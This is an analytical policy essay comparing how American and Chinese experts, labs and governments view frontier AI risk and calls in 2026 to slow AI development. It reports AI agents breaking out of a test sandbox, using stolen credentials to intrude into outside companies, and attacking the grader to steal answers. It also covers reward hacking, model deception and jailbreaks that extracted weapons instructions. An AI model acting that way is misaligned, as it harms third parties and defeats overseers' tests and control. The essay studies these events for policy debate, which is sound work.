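# AI risk perception and international competition: China, France and the Middle East compared with the United States

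## What is being compared, and what did American developers ask for?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable AI systems. President Trump rejected the idea, and officials and developers in China, France and the United Arab Emirates publicly declined to follow it. The refusals abroad may not mean that people there don't share the American developers' fear of AI. A minister in Paris or Abu Dhabi might refuse to slow down because he thinks the danger is small, or he might think it is large but suspect that the Americans want to preserve their lead.

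To tell these cases apart, we need to know which dangers the Americans have in mind, who is in the race, and what they asked for. The Americans asked for less than a pause, with conditions attached.

### The dangers in question

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change every few months. In September 2026 they included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released early that month. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* credits the model with major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work.

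Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A security team could use this ability to find and fix flaws, but a criminal gang could use it to break into a hospital's computers.

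Loss of control is a different worry because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched one scenario, summarised by Axios, in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The underlying technical problem is misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that nobody notices until the system has more freedom to act. Alignment is the work of preventing this.

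The fourth term, recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude, its family of models, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Code is only part of the job, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research. Recursive self-improvement is not itself a harm, but the trend worries people because if each generation helps to build the next one faster, developers have less time to find out whether the current one is misaligned before it starts shaping its successor. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that handing over the controls to a system that is not clearly aligned would be insane.

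In their extreme forms, misuse and loss of control both lead to catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Some people who build these systems think that chance is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

### Statements, policy and conduct

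A sentence like Hubinger's is evidence of what one man says he believes. To judge whether a company or a country takes a danger seriously, we can look at what people say, what governments require, and what developers do, though these often conflict.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes, and that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Policy was far less cautious, since the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules on AI. OpenAI itself paused parts of its frontier development after a security incident in July, but Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and influential critic of the industry, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including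 Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents.

Someone who read only Pachocki would count OpenAI among the most worried companies in the world, but would take it for an ordinary firm that dislikes being inspected if they followed only the fight over audits. A Chinese regulation or a French speech is likewise evidence about only one layer, so comparing a French speech with an American training pause can't show that the Americans care more.

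Conduct is probably the best evidence of the three, because it requires giving something up. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a company can delay a model for reasons unrelated to fear.

### Who builds what, and how far apart they are

The American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its lab Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can send questions and receive answers but don't get a copy of the model.

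The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Zhipu with GLM, and the e-commerce group Alibaba with Qwen. They are known abroad largely for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. France's Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, also publishes the weights of many of its models. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre, trains the Falcon models, while G42, a technology group with close ties to the ruling family, builds data centres and develops its own models. Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN in 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, and the company's plans include data centres and Arabic-language models.

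How far behind the Americans are they? For China the most recent estimate is a loose one. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, an article of 15 September in India's Business Standard, passes on the judgement of the American magazine Fortune that US companies remain "months ahead" in performance. That could mean three months or eleven. The other figures Kumari takes from Fortune are more exact, but they measure other things:

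| What Fortune compared | Figure |
|---|---|
| American share of the world's computing power, from a White House report | 74% |
| Share of tracked engineering tasks that Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi can handle, from the measurement firm Larridin | about 75% |
| Cost of doing those tasks with the Chinese models, relative to American ones | about one-fifth |
| Chinese open models' share of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models | 41% |

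A reader could use this table to argue either that China is far behind or that it has nearly caught up. Kumari adds that the American advantage remains on the most complex tasks. Those presumably include the ones that matter for recursive self-improvement. The gap may already be unimportant to a business that wants cheap help with its software.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) extends this point into a criticism of the whole American debate. Bauschard writes that one country can lead on benchmark scores while another leads in robotics, cyber defence or the number of factories that use AI, and that an American lead in September can vanish when a Chinese company releases a better model in October. He thinks a difference in capability matters when it is large enough to change what one side can do to the other. He is right that "the lead" is an imprecise phrase. But the lead in frontier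 models is the relevant one for the narrower question of whether American developers can slow down without falling behind, because frontier development is the work they propose to slow.

Fortune's figures compare the United States only with China, so they do not show how far behind Mistral, TII, G42 and HUMAIN are. All four are trying to catch up with the leading developers. The size of their gap matters less to the American argument, because the lead that American executives say they cannot risk is the one over China.

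### The July incident and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, in a sandbox, a test environment that is meant to be sealed off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet through it, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Axios names a second victim, the company Modal Labs. Nolan, writing in July, says the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Later accounts put more emphasis on the program that graded the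 agents. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, drawing on an investigation that the evaluation organisation METR published on 26 August, describes agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the grader. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents had done all of this without being asked, and the incident became one of the main reasons that American developers gave for wanting to slow down.

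On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and passed 1,200 within about a day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Pachocki of OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

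*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the widely read AI blogger thezvi, reprints the short letter in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time". They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because each is under intense competitive pressure, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

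The signatories want Washington to help develop a way to slow AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ball, who signed, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another signatory at OpenAI, Micah Carroll, went further and wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

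Because two such people could sign the same text, the letter is limited evidence of what its signatories fear. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, went through it clause by clause and objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He wrote that a casual reader will think of models that escape a test environment and hack a company, while many signatories mean machines that displace humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible but thinks this was the correct choice, since it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. That was a reasonable tactic, but it means a signature shows that someone wants the option to slow down and reveals little about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

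The signatures also came unevenly. A tally that thezvi reproduces, with staff numbers from LinkedIn as the denominators, looks like this:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, and senior people signed at a much higher rate than junior colleagues. A substantial number of Meta employees also signed, but xAI employees were conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

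### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) dropped the "may need" and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must now slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that as recently as January 2026, Amodei had called AI an existential risk but held that slowing it was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on without the democracies.

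He gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at building the next generation. Second, he points to the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents did little damage because its abilities were limited. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no calculation to support this. He also doesn't see the incident as a failure unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and others had had similar, milder ones.

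Amodei thinks the proposals for a pause in 2023 failed because it was unclear what developers would do with the extra time, since the models were too weak to teach anyone much about how a dangerous one might behave. He thinks today's models are good subjects for study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says pacing does not mean a halt to training.

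The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what this means in practice: desks, badges, company laptops, and roughly the permissions that internal risk teams have. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
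2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The New Indian Express describes the remedy as an antitrust waiver.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei sets out four levels, from a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, through testing of powerful models before release and a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, up to a full pause. He considers the top level unlikely. Either the parties could verify an agreement thoroughly, or it would have to be so limited that a cheat gained no decisive military advantage.

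The other two steps depend on the first. If outsiders can't see what a company is doing, they can't tell whether it has slowed down, and its rivals would be foolish to take its word for it.

### The China condition

In a passage that Bauschard quotes in full, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because China would move ahead if they slowed by more. He writes that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous for two reasons. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and if they came through safely, they would be in a position "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard shares some of the concern but finds the claim "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not show how an advantage in models becomes an advantage in war.

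Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but if Fortune's estimate is roughly right, the lead is only months long. Under his own rule, the democracies cannot gain that much time by themselves. Either China has to slow down as well, or the lead has to grow.

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries. He also wants better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of a more expensive one. According to The Indian Express, he expects that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

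An American slowdown of any length therefore depends on the export controls, which are also the part of the plan that a reader in Beijing would notice first. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Amodei would presumably answer that the lead is what allows the United States to slow down. But a country that is behind would see a request to cooperate on safety from someone who is also trying to cut off its supplies.

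Some American critics are suspicious for another reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and is preparing to go public. He asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei does have an interest in the outcome. That doesn't show he is insincere, and the leader of a race does give something up by slowing down, but it gives others a reason to judge the plan by what Anthropic does.

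### Who agreed, and with how much

Endorsements came quickly, and Reuters collected them along with governments' first reactions. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who had recently moved from running Google DeepMind to being chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, said that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details still needed work.

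None of these men agreed to the whole programme. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman endorsed pacing and adopted the first step, while Musk named no policy. Musk's three words also seem at odds with the absence of xAI's staff from the July letter.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, are not among the supporters Reuters lists for the call to slow AI. Their absence is weak evidence that they disagree, but it means that "the American position" is the position of some very prominent Americans and not of the industry. Executives can evidently believe that AI has made an enormous leap without joining a call to slow it, since Huang spoke openly in the same month of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically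 valuable work.

Dissent also comes from the other side. In the week before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

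### The second essay

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American law, proposing five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Every frontier company would be legally required to have the embedded evaluators, which were voluntary in September.

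He still opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He has also kept the China condition. He wants the United States to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and he backs three bills to that end, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with that law.

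By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. The commentator thezvi welcomes this but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Amodei, however, presents the arrangement as a promise kept. If thezvi is right, the easiest of the three steps, which a company can take on its own, had already been scaled back slightly within two months.

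## Do Chinese AI scientists and companies fear the same outcomes?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have said publicly that AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, and one of them said so at the UN Security Council more than three years before Amodei's first essay on pacing. The companies that build China's strongest models say far less about these risks. They have signed a voluntary safety pledge and run tests, but they publish few of the results, so outsiders can't easily tell what worries them. The directors of state-backed laboratories fall between these two groups, because they study the dangers and also advise the government on how fast to develop AI.

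### What the scientists have said

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council at Britain's invitation, alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Zeng warned of a long-term risk that AI would replace humankind and cause its extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from Nate Soares's organisation, MIRI. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. His warning was as stark as any in the American debate, and closer to Soares's views than to Amodei's September essay, which focused on hijacked computers.

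Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, worries more specifically about deception. In June 2025 the South China Morning Post reported his warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive people. Deception matters more than most faults because developers learn about a model mainly by testing it. If a model behaves well only while someone is watching, a clean test result is weak evidence of how it will behave otherwise. American laboratories worry about misalignment for the same reason.

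Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, is also at Tsinghua, where he is dean of the Institute for AI International Governance. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat Yao, Xue and the former diplomat Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs, people who bring an idea to government without waiting for officials to ask. One result of their efforts was CnAISDA, the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

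Research is better evidence than speeches because it takes months that a group could spend on other work. Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Some tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and others looked at misuse in biology and chemistry. By the spring of 2026, attention had moved to agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese papers on agents that put finishing the task ahead of safety or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate ones. A few months later, OpenAI's agents put finishing a task ahead of safety in much the same way at Hugging Face.

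Still, 15 papers a month is not many for a country with China's output in AI, and the people who write them may not be typical. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* who has watched experts from both countries also reports that their concerns are similar. Both are probably right about the people they meet, but a researcher who isn't worried about loss of control has little reason to attend a US-China safety dialogue.

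The New York Times reported a different mood in September 2026. According to *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of that report, the industry often ignores such discussions, says Jie Cai, a Tsinghua researcher who works on AI safety and on how people use computers. He and his colleagues still think AI is at a very early stage, and most attention goes to capabilities and innovation. Others in Chinese technology circles saw the warnings as a typically Western idea, or as "fear marketing" by American companies that want to hold back their Asian rivals.

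One interviewee asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something in a computer threatens it, when the Chinese authorities can cut the power to a whole city and take away people's phones. Her argument is reasonable for an AI that stays in one place, but weaker for Dean Ball's scenario of agents that spread across networks, including some in other countries.

A lack of funding also limits how many worried people anyone hears from. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, argues that money is the main bottleneck and that independent AI safety work in China has basically no funding. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could pay for a whole field. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and Beijing wants private donors to pay for schools and hospitals, not for organisations that set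 their own agenda. A graduate who cares about AI risk is therefore expected to find a "real" job sooner or later. So China's lack of anything like MIRI reflects how its philanthropy works as much as how worried people there are about AI.

### The state-backed laboratories

Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute. The lab's guiding idea, which it calls the AI-45° Law, is that safety should rise in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would climb at 45 degrees. In 2025 the lab and Concordia AI turned this into a framework for managing frontier risks. It covers seven areas:

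- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI carries out without control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

The framework uses two kinds of threshold for these areas. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer who crosses it should strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model. A red line is a level the drafters consider intolerable, and crossing it means suspending development, deployment or both. The lab's researchers tested recent frontier models and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones.

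Anthropic's safety staff would recognise nearly every item on that list. Shanghai AI Lab's framework also includes a written condition for stopping, which American critics often ask for. But the lab does not make the models that compete with GPT and Claude, and its red lines do not bind any of the companies that do.

Zhou's influence may grow through his work on standards. He chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs include people from a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the national computer emergency centre. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

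Not every state-affiliated expert ranks the dangers as Zhou does. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought a loss of control was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the same think tank tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its researchers treated misuse as a more pressing concern than loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in has since made it harder to argue that loss of control is unlikely to happen soon, at least on a small scale.

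### What the companies promise and publish

Of the three groups, company executives have said the least about AI risk. The best-known warning from inside a Chinese developer came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Reuters reported that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of the work that people do within ten to twenty, and he wanted technology companies to act as society's defenders. This is a serious fear, but it differs from Zeng's and Yao's because AI could take everyone's job while still obeying people.

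In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to red-team their models before release, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do and where they fail, and support research on frontier risks.

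Scott Singer, lead author of the study of CnAISDA, sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him but warns against reading too much into this consensus, because the Party's political goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. That is a fair caution about the companies' freedom to act, but it doesn't settle whether they have kept the promises. To judge that, we need to look at what they publish.

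The American research firm SemiAnalysis went through 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the results:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
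|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The same, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it could find a specific result, such as how often the model produced harmful output or how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded. A claim that the company had trained the model safely did not count.

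The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's result toward its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its best model and then released eight smaller copies would score one in nine. The count also includes 116 research models and starts three years before the companies promised to be more open. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages and said that a missing result does not mean the company ran no test. It gave no matching figure for American companies.

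SemiAnalysis also found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Chinese companies may run all these tests without publishing the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports of some kind for major launches.

The same gap appears in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. At the end of 2025, METR's list of these companies included none from mainland China, although Zhipu had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab's framework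 is the nearest Chinese equivalent.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to judge a company from this material, because it tested its models and published a bad result, but then offered the public a model that a beginner could misuse. In a public document on how it trains its models, DeepSeek writes that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and is building internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab 48. One of its technical papers also reports a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that a separate "risk control system" solved the problem. But when the China Media Project tried the model on DeepSeek's own website in 2025, its testers still got accurate instructions for making explosives and anthrax within about five minutes, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*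 They add that Alibaba's Qwen gave way to an old trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

Publishing a model's weights reveals more about a developer's view of misuse than any policy document, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Chinese developers argue that openness also helps defenders, and Hugging Face's response to the July break-in supports them. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. It also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The two reports are compatible, since a model that can investigate a break-in can probably also carry one out.

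The engineers at these companies describe the underlying fault in the same terms as the Americans do. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute read the technical papers of Chinese laboratories to see what incidents they admit to. In Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*

He reports that the papers describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and in some cases crashing the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in somebody else's systems. But every model showed reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable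 result of training a system hard towards an imperfect goal.

I think such a gloomy statement by a company about its own products is better evidence of shared concern than the 2024 pledge.

  

It is less certain that the public would hear of a serious incident. Zhipu has removed its public list of software flaws GLM-5.3 had found, and now says on its website that future findings will go out through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that American law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents anyway.

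Chinese AI companies show some signs of restraint. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. A staged release takes time and loses a company some customers, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a promise. But a company that feared hackers and gave no thought to extinction would do the same.

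### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which assesses American and Chinese models for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it combines a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards into a Risk Index, so a model scores worse if it can do more harm or refuses fewer harmful requests.

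*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported earlier that the highest index recorded had risen over one year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas. In cyber offence, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that their developers had been working on safeguards. Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

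Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, five days after publishing the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*. By 12 August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from the new version, if its tests are harder, and the results do not reflect on China alone because the platform has covered both countries. Still, a Beijing-based group chose China's largest AI conference to present a platform that scores Chinese products for loss of control, which suggests that the subject is not taboo in China.

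### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei's second essay and one by Altman both came out on 30 November 2026. Both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had done real harm to his company's competitive position. Two days later, some of China's senior AI advisers responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, held by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays the South China Morning Post's account of the debate.

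Gao Wen was the bluntest. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He said regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

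Gao then made an exception, saying he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The exception is large because a system that builds its own successor might well do both. Amodei also aims his speed limits at such systems, so the two men might restrict some of the same ones.

Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, objected to powerful figures with vested interests setting the pace of AI. He said evidence and market forces should set it instead. He described AI as an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it with civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and constant innovation. He wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

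Gong's comparison with aviation supports the Americans' case more than Gong may have intended. Aviation regulators spend years certifying a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. China's regulator was among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. A government that treated AI the same way would sometimes have to stop it. It would also have trouble withdrawing an open-weight model, because copies would already be on other people's computers.

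Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned the panel that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he also said recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it.

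If Xue is right, Gao's exception is hard to apply, because a rule against systems that can rewrite their own goals works only if someone notices in time that a system can do so. Amodei proposes slowing all frontier AI development to give researchers more time to find out. Xue preferred to focus on how models behave rather than slow their development. Gong's incident reports would help with that, but they come after the incident and are most useful when people are still able to learn from it.

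The panel therefore shared much of the American fear but rejected the proposed remedy. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, draws the same distinction in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Amodei's plan includes export controls, so a Chinese scientist who fully agreed with him about loss of control would still have a reason to reject the plan.

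The panellists saw room to work with Washington, particularly through the AI dialogue and incident channel that followed the September summit between Xi and Trump. Gong wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Schaefer doubts this would work well in practice, because she thinks China's handling of COVID suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a major security incident.

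### Are they repeating the Party's line?

A sceptic could discount all of this because Chinese experts speak under political constraints. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, shrewd people generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent figure will sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not he agrees with it. People have more room to speak when the leadership has not yet formed a clear opinion.

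The objection is strongest against the rejection of a slowdown. Gong's remark about vested interests closely resembles what state media had been printing since September. The Party-owned Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the American executives of an "ulterior motive", which was to keep their market dominance. China Daily had called the appeals a "coordinated play", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Gong may believe what he said, and the suspicion is not unreasonable (some American critics share it), but he would have had good reason to say it even if he didn't believe it.

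The argument that Chinese scientists are repeating the government's position is weaker against the early warnings. Zeng spoke about extinction in July 2023, four months before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international statement on frontier AI risks. Nearly three years later, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the world could not ignore the risk of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Zeng can't have been copying a position the government had not yet taken. The work of Yao, Xue and Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs also suggests that some of the influence ran from the scientists to the state.

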